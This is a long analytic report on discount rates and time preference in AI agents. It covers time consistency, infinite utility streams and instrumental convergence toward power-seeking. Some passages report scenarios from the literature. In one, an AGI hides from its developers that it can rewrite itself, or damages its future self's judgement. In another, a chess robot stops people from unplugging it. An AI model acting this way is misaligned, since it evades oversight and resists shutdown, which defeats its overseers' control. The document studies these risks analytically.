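Now take an agent that halves the value of a payoff for every day of delay. On day 0, it prefers the 100 due on day 30 to the 120 due on day 31, because the extra day of delay makes the 120 worth only 60 relative to the 100. It has the same preference on day 30 for the same reason, so the trader cannot sell it an exchange in one direction and then the reverse. This agent is consistent, even though it is far more impatient than almost any human and values a payoff thirty days away at about a billionth of its immediate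 value. Any agent with a constant daily discount factor below 0.83 (100/120) takes the 100 whenever it is asked, and any agent with a higher factor waits for the 120. The money pump therefore gives us no reason to expect either a low or a high rate of pure time preference.

### Calendar dates, deadlines and unknown hazards

If the weights depend only on delay, a constant rate is the only consistent one. But they could also depend on the date itself. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne next 26 September, which a person might value because of how far away the day is or because it is their birthday. Only the distance changes as the day approaches, so weights that depend only on the date can be consistent without a constant rate.

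Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which weights are consistent when an agent may use a different set at each age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. They proved that the agent will stick to its plans in every possible environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

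To be consistent over time, an agent's later weights must be its first weights, all multiplied by the same number. This does not change which plan comes out best, so the agent has no reason to change its mind. If the weights change in any other way, the ratio between the weights of some two dates must change. There would then be a pair of rewards, one on each date, between which the agent is indifferent at first but later prefers one to the other.

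An agent can start with any weights and be consistent over time, as long as it keeps them attached to the same dates. For example, an agent that dreads pain on Mondays more than on other days is consistent, and so is one that counts everything before 1 January 2040 equally and nothing after it.

An agent whose deadline keeps moving forward never reaches it. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. It can stop now for a reward of 1/2, at the next step for 2/3, at the step after that for 3/4, and so on. At each step it prefers to wait for the slightly larger reward at the next step, so it never stops and gets nothing. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 per step carries on twice and then takes the 3/4. In AI training, an agent that cared only about reward before the end of the current episode would have a fixed deadline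 and could be consistent until then, while an agent that always cared only about the next thirty days would have a moving deadline.

The agent with the moving deadline could do better by treating its later selves as other players in a game and predicting their moves. Expecting its next self to stop, it would carry on once and collect 2/3. But stopping at once is part of another equally stable pattern, and Lattimore and Hutter found that such games can have several solutions with different payoffs. They suggest avoiding the problem by using consistent weights from the start. They also proved that the loss from inconsistency cannot exceed a sum of the differences between the weights the agent uses at different times by more than an arbitrarily small amount. Rounding errors in a constant rate would therefore not cause serious trouble, and an agent under pressure to be consistent would have little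 left to gain once it came close.

Hyperbolic weights can also be consistent over time if they come from the agent's uncertainty about how dangerous the world is. Suppose the agent has no pure time preference and thinks the hazard rate r is constant but unknown, with an exponential distribution whose mean is h. Its chance of surviving to time t is the average of e^(−rt) over r, which is 1/(1 + ht). *Equilibria of Time-inconsistent Stopping for One-dimensional Diffusion Processes* (2022) generalizes this formula to a family of hyperbolic curves that are averages of exponential ones. Ahmed points out, contrary to Sozou, that such an agent would not reverse its preferences, because the longer it survives, the lower the hazard rate it should infer and the more patient it becomes. After surviving for a time s, it discounts a further delay t by (1 + hs)/(1 + h(s + t)), which keeps the ratio between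 the weights of any two dates the same as at the start. A hyperbolic pattern in an AI system's answers on a single day is therefore not enough to show that its plans will be inconsistent over time.

### Rewriting one's own discount rate

Human beings who discount hyperbolically can join a savings scheme or give a friend money to hold, but they cannot edit their preferences. An AI system might be able to. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, ask what an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with roughly human abilities across the board, would do if it found that its later selves would overturn its plans. Their agent gives utility t periods from now a weight of 1/(1 + t). They argue that it can't simply accept its future self's different choices, because its present weights already express how it wants those choices to go. If it can rewrite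 itself easily, it will change the weights to

1 / (1 + t + m)

where m is the number of periods since the change. In the voucher example, an agent that made this change on day 0 would have m = 30 on day 30. The 100 available that day would have a weight of 1/31 and the 120 available the next day a weight of 1/32, as they did on day 0, so the agent would wait for the 120.

The change preserves the agent's present preferences, including its strong preference for today over tomorrow on the day it makes the change, but it makes the agent more patient as it ages. Ten years later, a payoff one year away would count for about 91% as much as an immediate one, compared with less than 0.3% without the change. The agent did not aim to become patient, and it would have had no reason to if its early self had not wanted to control its later ones.

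An agent with a constant discount rate has no such reason to change it, however steep the rate is. Its later selves will rank every pair of outcomes as it does now, so it would refuse to remove its discounting, like the AI that valued a discounted total of theorems. Proposals to make AI systems safer by building in steep discounting are therefore more likely to work if the rate is constant.

The exception is when other agents react to its preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy take up an argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that advanced systems would usually try to preserve their goals, but might change them to gain an advantage over others. For example, a system might give itself a dislike of yielding to blackmail so that nobody would bother to blackmail it. Similarly, an impatient system might make itself patient if valuable partners would sign long contracts only with systems they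 could see were patient. Whether this happens depends on the system's surroundings, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) makes the same point about goals in general. It accepts that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal in some environments, but argues that this does not hold in every environment.

Miller and Yampolskiy also list reasons why an inconsistent AGI might leave its preferences unchanged. Its creators may have locked them, or it may dislike changing them. Until its developers can no longer control it, it may want to hide from them that it can rewrite itself. After its abilities have grown very rapidly, it may not want to spend even a few nanoseconds on the change, because the expansion of the universe constantly carries resources out of reach. Or it may control its future self by cruder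 means, such as reducing that self's intelligence or distorting the information it receives, so that following the old plan becomes its safest option. This last possibility seems worse than a rewritten discount function for people trying to predict or oversee the system, because the AI would be deliberately damaging its own judgement.

They think that an AGI whose preferences emerged unpredictably from training would almost certainly be inconsistent, because almost all discount functions are. This argument is weak because it assumes that training would pick among possible functions of delay more or less at random. An agent whose goals never refer to delay, such as ending a disease or winning a match by Friday, is consistent without having had to avoid the inconsistent functions. Their other argument, that an AGI may pick up inconsistency from human preferences, is more plausible for systems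 that learn from human writing.

### Whether capable agents avoid exploitation

The money pump shows that an agent with certain preferences could lose out. Predicting that advanced AI systems will not have those preferences also requires assuming that they will not be exploitable. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument for this assumption. The argument is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent and will drop the less competent ones, so if exploitability makes a system less competent, these pressures should remove it.

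Bales thinks the pressures toward consistency are real but too weak to guarantee it. An exploitable preference does no harm unless someone knows about it and is willing and able to exploit it. People can also profit from a perfectly consistent agent by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market. Making preferences fully consistent takes effort that developers could spend on other things, such as teaching the system about finance. Checking every choice against every other can also require an impossible amount of computation. Company boards face fierce competition, but many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles in which two of three members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Bales concludes that we should expect AGI to be more consistent than it would otherwise be, mainly in situations that it is likely to meet and where exploitation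 is a serious risk.

Training would probably select more strongly against time inconsistency than against inconsistencies that only a clever trader would find. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps postponing and ends up with nothing, even though nobody is trying to exploit it. A developer training systems to finish long projects would notice that some never finish, and would select against them. This would favour any discount weights that led systems to complete their plans. It would not favour a particular discount rate, except that a system with a very steep rate might not think the end of a long project worth working for.

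Bales also argues that we can describe any sequence of choices as consistent if we let preferences depend on time in any way. A person who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and another to get the apple back may simply like having a banana at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that. The agent in the voucher example might likewise enjoy holding a voucher for 120 throughout the month and one for 100 at the end. The trader's fees are a loss only if the agent cares about nothing except how much it receives and when. We therefore need to know something about an agent's goals before we can use consistency to predict its choices.

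Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, makes a more basic objection. People concerned with AI safety often claim that theorems show an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about, and better in none. Thornley found that none of the theorems they cite shows this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns which preferences we can represent as maximising expected utility, not whether an agent will lose money. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how the agent will choose.

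His main target is completeness, the requirement that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg with the dollar. Such a person could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. But they can avoid this by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. This rule never requires them to act against a preference, because nothing in their preferences forced them to make the swap.

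Under the same rule, the hyperbolic agent would have to refuse the exchange back to the 100 on day 30, since accepting would leave it with less than the voucher it gave up on day 0. But at that moment it strictly prefers 100 minus the fee to 120 tomorrow, so it would have to act against its preference. Strotz's result therefore still holds, despite Thornley's objection, for agents that have definite preferences between payoffs at different dates. But an AI system might not have such preferences. It might have no preference between 100 units in 2040 and 150 in 2060, and still have none if the 150 became 160. No single discount rate ρ would describe such an agent.

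### Caring less about a more distant self

Parfit suggested another reason to discount one's own future. He thought that my reason for special concern about my future is partly psychological connectedness, the number of direct links between my mind now and my mind later, such as memories, intentions, beliefs and traits of character. These links weaken over time, so it can be rational for me to care less about my further future. This is not a pure time preference by this report's definition, because the reason for discounting is the weakening of the links, not lateness itself. But it would look like one to an observer, and Frederick and colleagues called it the most compelling argument for positive time preference.

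Ahmed replies that the argument supports only exploitable preferences. He assumes that each link has a constant chance of breaking in any short period, but that some kinds of link last longer than others. Suppose, unrealistically, that Alice loses half of her remaining memory links and a fifth of her remaining character links every day, and gives the two kinds equal weight. Today, she would value a benefit two days away at 68% of the same benefit one day away, and a benefit three days away at 72% of the same benefit two days away. Her discount rate falls with delay because the fast-breaking links soon disappear and the durable ones remain. If she discounts this way afresh each day, she is open to the kind of trades that left her with 50 and 50.

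Parfit also thought that continuity matters. Two stages of a life are continuous if a chain of strongly connected stages joins them, however little they have in common directly. Ahmed shows that giving continuity its own weight does not help, because it acts like a link that never breaks. Discounting by the chance that continuity will end could produce a constant rate, but then Alice would be discounting for risk and would have no reason to discount a future she was certain to reach. She could avoid exploitation if she grew more patient with age in the right way, as the rewritten AGI does. Ahmed doubts that this fits Parfit's argument, since Alice's links to next week may be just as strong this year as they were last year.

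Defenders of Parfit could say that Alice's later selves are partly other people, so harming them is not straightforwardly harming herself. This does not justify the trades in Ahmed's example, because each of her selves prefers 60 and 60 to 50 and 50.

Parfit and Ahmed wrote about people, and an AI system's links to its future could follow a different pattern. Its dispositions do not fade while its developers leave its learned parameters alone, though it may lose what it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends. The large breaks come when the developers retrain it. Suppose they retrain it at the start of 2030 and again at the start of 2031, and the same half of its dispositions survives each time while the other half changes. In 2029 the system shares as much with its 2031 self as with its 2030 self, so on Parfit's grounds it should count benefits in the two years equally. Once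 2030 arrives, it should count a benefit in 2031 half as much as one now. In 2029 it would therefore give up 10 units in 2030 to get 11 in 2031, and in 2030 it would give up those 11 to get 6 at once, a loss of 4. If each retraining instead changed a random half of all its dispositions, the system would give 2030 and 2031 weights of 1/2 and 1/4 in 2029, and weights of 1 and 1/2 once 2030 arrived. Both weights double, which satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition, so nobody could exploit the system in this way.

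Copying separates connectedness from time more sharply. If developers store a copy today and run it unchanged in 2080, that copy will be as closely connected to today's system as a copy they start a minute from now. Connectedness gives the system no reason to care less about the stored copy's good because of the fifty-year wait. A thousand copies started today would also each be fully connected to the original at first, then drift apart as their experiences differed.

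Copies could also disagree about how patient to be. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI that sends a clone to another solar system at close to the speed of light. The clone will have experienced less time when it returns, so if their discounting depends on elapsed time, the two may prefer different trade-offs. A copy that spent a year switched off could differ from its original for the same reason, if each measured time by how long it had been running. Even if each copy discounted at a constant rate, a group of copies with different rates could make inconsistent choices together. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) notes that a society of people with different constant rates may have a collective rate that is not constant, and Ahmed makes the same argument about a single mind that averages a patient system and an impatient one.

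Connectedness matters only to the extent that an AI system cares about its own future. A system that wants a disease to disappear has no reason to care less about 2080 just because whatever is running then will have little in common with it. Its successor might not pursue the same goal, but that is a hazard that better safeguards could reduce.

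## The difficulty of an undiscounted, endless future

An agent that gives every date the same weight is consistent over time, but if its future has no end, it may be unable to tell which of two plans is better. Suppose one plan gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while another gives nothing for the first 100 steps and 1 at every step after that. The first plan is clearly better, because it gives more at first and the same afterwards. With γ = 1, however, both sums are infinite, so an agent that ranks plans by their undiscounted sums has no reason to choose the first. Any discounting gives the first plan a higher value. At γ = 0.99, it is worth 100 and the second about 37.

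In other cases every plan has a finite value, but there is always a better one. Suppose an agent has one unit of a resource that doubles every year, and can use it once for a benefit equal to the amount. Using it after n years is worth 2ⁿ, so an agent that does not discount always does better to wait another year. If it reasons this way every year, it never uses the resource and gets nothing. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

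A small discount rate doesn't help this agent. With a discount factor of γ, waiting n years is worth (2γ)ⁿ, which grows with n whenever γ is above ½. Tannira and Bettencourt find the same for any reward that always grows faster than the agent discounts. A risk of loss may not help either. If the resource has a 5% chance of disappearing each year, the expected value of waiting n years is 1.9ⁿ, so an agent that maximises expected value will wait until the resource disappears.

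Discounting does help if there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. Suppose the benefit is 1 − 1/amount, which never reaches 1. An agent with γ = 1 still waits forever, because each doubling adds a little. With γ = 0.99 it uses the resource after six years, and with γ = 0.999 after nine. More generally, if the utility of each period lies between 0 and some maximum M, the discounted sum can't exceed M/(1 − γ), so any positive rate of pure time preference makes the sum converge.

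### Koopmans's postulates

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, did not start by assuming that people discount. He started with five conditions that seem reasonable for any measure of how good an endless stream is:

- Continuity: a small change in a stream makes only a small difference to its value. The size of a change is the largest difference it makes at any single date.
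- Sensitivity: some change in the first period alone makes a difference to the stream's value.
- Non-complementarity: the ranking of outcomes in the first period does not depend on what comes later, and the ranking of later streams does not depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: if two streams have the same first period, removing it from both and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which is better.
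- Boundedness: there is a best stream and a worst one.

Koopmans proved that these conditions imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. If one outcome is better than another, an impatient agent wants the better one first. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out a version that Koopmans published in 1972, with slightly different postulates. An agent that satisfies them must rank streams x₁, x₂, x₃, … by

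(1 − α) × [u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + …]

for some α strictly between 0 and 1. Here α is a discount factor, and multiplying by 1 − α makes the weights add up to 1.

The postulates imply impatience without stating it, largely because they combine continuity with an endless future. The choice between a single payment of 1 now and a payment of ε at every date forever shows why. If all dates have equal weight, the permanent payment is better for any ε above 0, because it eventually adds up to more, but it is worse when ε is 0. The ranking therefore flips when every payment changes by only a tiny amount, which continuity rules out. With a discount factor of α, the two options are equally good at ε = 1 − α, so the ranking changes without a jump.

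The same example illustrates an objection Parfit considered, that without discounting a small permanent benefit could justify any sacrifice today. Lauwers reports that the economist Kenneth Arrow raised the same objection to treating all generations alike. Koopmans said he had an ethical preference for treating generations equally, but thought it conflicted with the mathematics. In his Nobel lecture he described the effect of discounting on distant generations as "perhaps a pity, but not a sin".

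Some of the postulates are open to question. Koopmans himself regarded independence between periods as a convenience rather than a realistic assumption. Lauwers points out that continuity depends on how we measure the distance between two streams, and that under some measures every ranking is continuous.

### Equal treatment of all dates

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, explored whether impatience is avoidable. One of his results, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, concerns endless streams whose utility at each date is a number between 0 and 1. No complete ranking, meaning one that covers every pair of streams, meets all of these conditions:

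1. Continuity, as Koopmans used it.
2. Pareto: if stream x is at least as good as stream y at every date and better at one or more dates, x is better than y.
3. Equal treatment: swapping the utilities of any two dates gives an equally good stream.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no way of ranking all streams by a numerical score satisfies both Pareto and equal treatment, even if the score need not be continuous.

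A short proof starts by supposing that such a function exists. We can write all the fractions between 0 and 1 in an endless list, so we can give each date its own fraction. For each number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with 1 at every date whose fraction is below r and 0 at all other dates. Let y(r) be the same stream with one of the 0s changed to 1. By Pareto, y(r) has a higher score than x(r), so there is a gap between their scores.

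Let s be a number larger than r. The stream x(s) pays at every date when x(r) does, and at infinitely many others, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. If the extra payment in y(r) falls on a date when x(s) pays nothing, we can move it to one of those other dates. By equal treatment, this does not change the score. Then x(s) pays whenever the altered y(r) does, and at further dates, so by Pareto x(s) has the higher score. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r, and no two gaps overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each number between 0 and 1 could be matched with a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

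Diamond's result follows from this proof. He had shown that any complete ranking that satisfies continuity and Pareto can be represented by a numerical score. Since no such score treats all dates equally, no such ranking can either.

An agent could still have a complete ranking that does not come from a score. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete rankings satisfy both Pareto and equal treatment, but his proof relied on the axiom of choice, so it did not show how to construct one. Lauwers and William Zame later showed that no such ranking can be described explicitly. Since a computer program is an explicit description, no program could compute one. An AI system that ranked endless streams would have to treat some dates unequally, ignore some improvements or leave some pairs of streams unranked.

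### Ranking endless streams without a discount rate

Ramsey avoided infinite sums by assuming that enjoyment has a maximum rate B, which he called bliss, and looking for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. If an agent can get at most 1 at each step, the steady stream has a total shortfall of 0 and the late stream has one of 100, so the steady stream is better.

Ramsey's friend John Maynard Keynes found a simple way to derive how much to save. Suppose a nation saves £z a year and spends £1 more this year. It would then need an extra 1/z of a year to save as much, which would delay bliss by that long. The loss is (B − U)/z, where U is the present rate of enjoyment. At the best rate of saving, this loss equals the value of spending the extra pound, so z times that value equals B − U. Ramsey applied the rule to a family with £500 a year. On his figures, it should save about £300,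 which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest, and live on £200.

Minimising the shortfall works only if enjoyment has a maximum and some plan approaches it fast enough. A plan with a shortfall of 1/n in year n gets arbitrarily close to the maximum, but its total shortfall is infinite. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans described the method as a way out of his own dilemma. Instead of ranking every stream, he ranked a limited set and showed that all the others were clearly worse. When he applied this to a model of a growing economy, counting welfare per head, he found that zero was the smallest discount rate for which a best plan existed, so his general theorem did not rule out an undiscounted solution to that problem.

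The overtaking criterion, which Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, compares running totals and needs no maximum. In the version that Lauwers describes, stream x is at least as good as stream y if, from some date onwards, x's running total is never behind y's, and x is better if y is not also at least as good as x. The steady stream is 100 ahead of the late stream from step 100 onwards, so it is better. A single period can also make a difference without any discounting, since the stream 1, 1, 1, … stays 1 ahead of the stream 0, 1, 1, … for ever. This contradicts the claim in HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* that if every generation counts equally, no single generation counts at all. Arrow's problem remains, because any permanent gain will eventually overtake any temporary loss.

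The overtaking criterion leaves some pairs of streams unranked. The running totals of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … alternate in which is larger, so neither stream is at least as good as the other. The criterion is also not entirely neutral between dates. It ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, … because the first stream's total is never behind and is ahead half the time, a preference that Lauwers describes as a form of impatience. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) proved in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no numerical score reproduces the criterion. The criterion also doesn't help the agent with the doubling resource, because using the resource a year later is always better, so there is still no best plan.

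An agent could instead maximise its long-run average reward per step. This produces a single number and treats all dates alike, but the steady stream and the late stream both have an average of 1. That would be true even if the late stream gave no reward for a billion steps. An agent that cared only about this average would be indifferent to any temporary benefit or harm, including a benefit that started in fifty years and lasted for ten. It would also make any temporary sacrifice for a permanent gain of 0.001 per step.

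The mathematician David Blackwell studied a finer standard in 1962. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation, is Blackwell optimal if it is the best policy at every γ close enough to 1. This standard ranks the steady stream above the late stream, because the steady stream is worth more at every γ below 1. Blackwell proved that a Blackwell optimal policy always exists if there are finitely many situations and actions and what happens next depends only on the current situation and action.

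How close to 1 γ must be depends on the problem. An agent choosing between 1 now and 2 after 100 steps will wait if γ is above about 0.993, but if the wait is 10,000 steps, γ must be above about 0.99993. So no single discount factor below 1 is high enough for every problem. Blackwell's proof does not apply to the doubling resource, because there are infinitely many possible amounts. Even when the benefit can't exceed 1, the best waiting time keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so no waiting time is best at every γ close to 1. A Blackwell-optimal agent also prefers a reward of 1 now to the same reward later, as every γ below 1 implies. This slight pure time preference only breaks ties, so the agent would wait for a reward of 1.001.

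An agent would still be indifferent between the steady stream and the late one if it limited the value of the whole future instead of the value of each period. For example, it could value a stream at 1 − e^(−S), where S is the stream's undiscounted sum, so that no stream would be worth more than 1. Every stream with an infinite sum would then be worth exactly 1.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to count only a finite future. If there is a last date T, the undiscounted sum has a finite number of terms, and equal treatment no longer conflicts with anything. Ramsey showed that someone who lives for exactly T years should, if T is long, save at first and later spend the savings, which he called "splashing". The agent with the doubling resource waits until the last year to use it. If the agent does not care about anything after T, this is the deadline described earlier. If T is when the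 agent expects the world to end, the agent has no bias about time, but its plans depend on getting that date right.

### How much of this applies to an AI agent

For an AI that must rank every pair of endless streams, these theorems are a reason to give up either equal treatment or Pareto. But nothing forces an AI to have a complete ranking. It could use the overtaking criterion and have no preference between streams that the criterion doesn't rank. As the earlier discussion of incomplete preferences showed, such an agent can avoid sure losses. Lauwers regards incompleteness as the natural result of taking an unbiased position. A system whose goals came from training might never have had preferences between most endless streams.

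An AI that satisfied Koopmans's postulates would have a positive rate of pure time preference, but the postulates don't constrain its size. A rate of one billionth a year is enough to make an infinite sum of bounded utilities converge. At that rate, an outcome loses half its weight in about 693 million years, and a benefit due in fifty years keeps 99.999995% of its weight. No experiment could distinguish this agent from one with no pure time preference. Koopmans's result therefore doesn't help us determine whether a promise due in fifty years could motivate an AI system.

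For plans that affect the whole future, though, a tiny positive discount rate can lead to very different choices from a rate of zero. Lauwers imagines a forest that people can either manage for ever, with a utility of 0.25 in every generation, or eventually use up. To use it up, they restrain themselves for n generations, with a utility of 0.1 each, then cut as much as they can for the next n, with a utility of 1 each. After that there is no forest and no utility. If the discount weights add up to 1, then at every positive rate close to zero, managing the forest for ever is worth 0.25, while the best plan that destroys it is worth about 0.30. At 0.1% per generation, that plan destroys the forest after about 1,600 generations, and a lower rate only postpones the destruction. Under the overtaking criterion, preserving the forest is better. Giving an AI a very small discount rate just to make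 the sums converge would also give it a reason to eventually use up anything that could have lasted for ever.

If the future is finite, an AI has no endless streams of reward to rank. Physical limits do rule out the most extreme examples, since a gram of material that doubled every year would outweigh all the ordinary matter in the observable universe in less than two centuries. But the problem of infinite sums remains unless the agent is certain that the future is finite. If it gave even a one-in-a-million chance to an endless future with the same positive reward at every step, its expected undiscounted sum would be infinite.

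Even if an agent is certain that everything will end some day, its expected sum of undiscounted rewards may be infinite. An agent with ρ = 0 has a finite expected sum if it faces a known, constant hazard. But if it is uncertain about the hazard rate, as in the earlier example, its chance of surviving to time t might be 1/(1 + ht), where h is the mean of the rates it thinks possible. This chance falls to zero, so the agent is certain to end eventually, yet its expected lifetime is infinite. With a reward of 1 a year, its expected sum is infinite too. A similar question arises in ethics about how many people will ever live. Hammond and Stern (2018) derive a utilitarian objective that treats people equally even though the size of the population is variable and uncertain.

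Many decisions do not raise the problem because the options differ at only a few dates. Suppose an AI can give up 10 units now to receive 20 in fifty years, and everything else will be the same whichever it chooses. The differences sum to 10, even if the total for each option is infinite. The AI should accept under the overtaking criterion, under Ramsey's method, if that applies, and at every γ close enough to 1. An AI that maximised its average reward would be indifferent. Basu and Mitra's *Possibility Theorems for Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams Equitably* also avoids the impossibility in various ways by weakening Pareto or restricting the set of streams. The difficulty returns when a choice affects the whole future, such as whether to keep building up resources or start using them.

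## Instrumental convergence and how much patience it needs

Several writers on AI have argued that almost any sufficiently capable agent would behave patiently, giving up something today to have more resources later, whatever its final goals. Even if they are right, such agents could still have a substantial pure time preference, because the rewards for gathering resources may be so large that an impatient agent would gather them too.

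*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2013), gives the example of a robot that wants only to play and win at chess. The robot can't win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting them.

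Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that some means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a more recent statement of the argument, compares these means to fuel, which almost every driver needs to stop for at some point, wherever they are going. But a driver going only to the end of the street can do without it.

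### What the argument assumes about time

Bostrom's argument for survival assumes that the agent has a final goal that "extends some way into the future". Such an agent has a reason to survive because it can help achieve the goal later. For the argument to apply to the chess robot, the robot must care about games that would take place after it is unplugged. If it cared only about the current game, it would have a reason to resist unplugging until that game ended, but not afterwards.

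Bostrom also says that a superintelligent agent with no rivals might choose not to develop a technology if its discount rate were so high that it did not want to invest. He argues that an agent that discounts exponentially would still keep expanding into space. The speed of light limits its growth, so the present value of the resources it will gain in the far future shrinks towards zero, but the present value of the resources it will spend to gain them shrinks just as fast.

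Suppose a space probe costs c to launch and brings in resources worth b after a delay of d years. The present value of launching it t years from now is

γ^t × (γ^d × b − c)

The factor γ^t is always positive, so it does not affect whether the launch is worthwhile. If launching a probe is worthwhile today, launching an identical one in a million years will be too. Impatience does affect the decision through the factor γ^d, which discounts the benefit for the delay between spending resources on a probe and benefiting from it. If that delay is forty years, an agent with a pure time preference of 1% a year needs a return of about 1.5 times the resources it spends, and an agent with a rate of 10% needs about 55 times.

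Impatience also reduces the value of expansion to the agent. If its resources grow with the square of time, as Bostrom thinks they roughly might during some periods, the total discounted value is proportional to 1/ρ³, where ρ is the discount rate. Multiplying the rate by ten makes the expansion worth a thousand times less. The agent might still want to expand because, as Bostrom points out, launching one successful self-reproducing probe could eventually bring in much of the observable universe.

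### How much patience an investment needs

We can work out exactly how patient an agent must be to make a particular investment. Suppose it can have 1 unit of what it values every year from now on, or nothing for k years and then M units every year for ever. The first option is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). The second is M times as large but starts k years later, so it is worth Mγ^k/(1 − γ). The agent should wait if Mγ^k is greater than 1, which means that

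γ > M^(−1/k)

or, in terms of the rate of pure time preference, ρ < (ln M)/k. The table gives the yearly discount factor above which the agent waits.

| Yearly gain from waiting (M) | Wait of 1 year | Wait of 10 years | Wait of 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 2 times | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 times | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

If ten years of preparation would multiply its yearly reward by 1,000, an agent that discounts by nearly half each year will still prepare. If the gain is only 20%, the agent will prepare only if it discounts by less than 2% a year. An agent barely patient enough to wait a decade for a doubling is also barely patient enough to wait a century for a thousandfold gain.

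This makes power-seeking weak evidence of a low ρ. Suppose an AI spends ten years building factories that will multiply its output by 1,000. We can conclude that its yearly discount factor is above about 0.50, but an agent just above that threshold would give a benefit due in fifty years a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a promise of it to have any practical influence. If the AI had spent ten years on a project that raised its output by only 20%, we could conclude that it would give the fifty-year promise a weight of at least 0.40, provided it thought the promise was credible. An AI's willingness to wait a long time for modest gains is therefore better evidence of its patience.

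The threshold applies to the agent's total discount rate. If the agent also faces a hazard of h per year, it waits only if ρ + h is below (ln M)/k. An AI that accepts a small, slow gain must therefore have a low ρ, but an AI that rejects one might have a low ρ too and expect someone to shut it down before the gain arrives.

M measures the gain in what the agent cares about, which may be much smaller than the gain in its resources. Bostrom discusses an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check its count repeatedly. If it is already 99.9% sure, reaching certainty would give an M of only about 1.001. It would give up ten years of success for that only if its yearly discount factor were at least about 0.9999. Bostrom's agent keeps acquiring resources because doing so has no relevant downside and no other action would serve its goal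 better.

Being able to borrow further weakens the inference from power-seeking to patience. Suppose an agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.3 can borrow and lend at 5%. Without borrowing, it would refuse to wait ten years for a thousandfold gain. But at 5% interest, the later income is worth about 614 times as much today as the earlier income, so the agent should choose the later income and borrow against it to spend at once. The lenders would then do the waiting. This works only if the agent wants things that money can buy and lenders trust it to repay.

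An agent might not discount the future but stop caring after a deadline N years away. For this agent, waiting k years to multiply its yearly payoff by M is better only if (N − k)M is greater than N. If a ten-year wait brings a thousandfold gain, the deadline must be more than about ten years and four days away. If the same wait brings a 20% gain, the deadline must be more than sixty years away.

An agent needs almost no patience to have a reason to pursue some of the means on Bostrom's list. If it wants something to happen in the next hour, it usually has a reason to survive for that hour, and to acquire useful resources if it could do so in a few minutes. The faster an AI can build and learn, the smaller k becomes, so very capable systems could seek power even if they discounted the future far more steeply than most people do.

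### What the theorems on power-seeking prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the first formal theory of when an agent's best policy is to seek power. It uses Markov decision processes, the finite models that Blackwell's proof covers, in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a reward to each state, and the agent knows all the rules and always chooses the best policy.

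They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve different goals from there. In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average covers a range of reward functions. The agent can't control its present reward, so the formula subtracts it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

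If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If it must return immediately after visiting the neighbouring state, its power is close to 2/3 when γ is close to 0, because only the next step counts, and falls to about 0.58 when γ is 1, because the agent can spend only half its time in a better neighbouring state.

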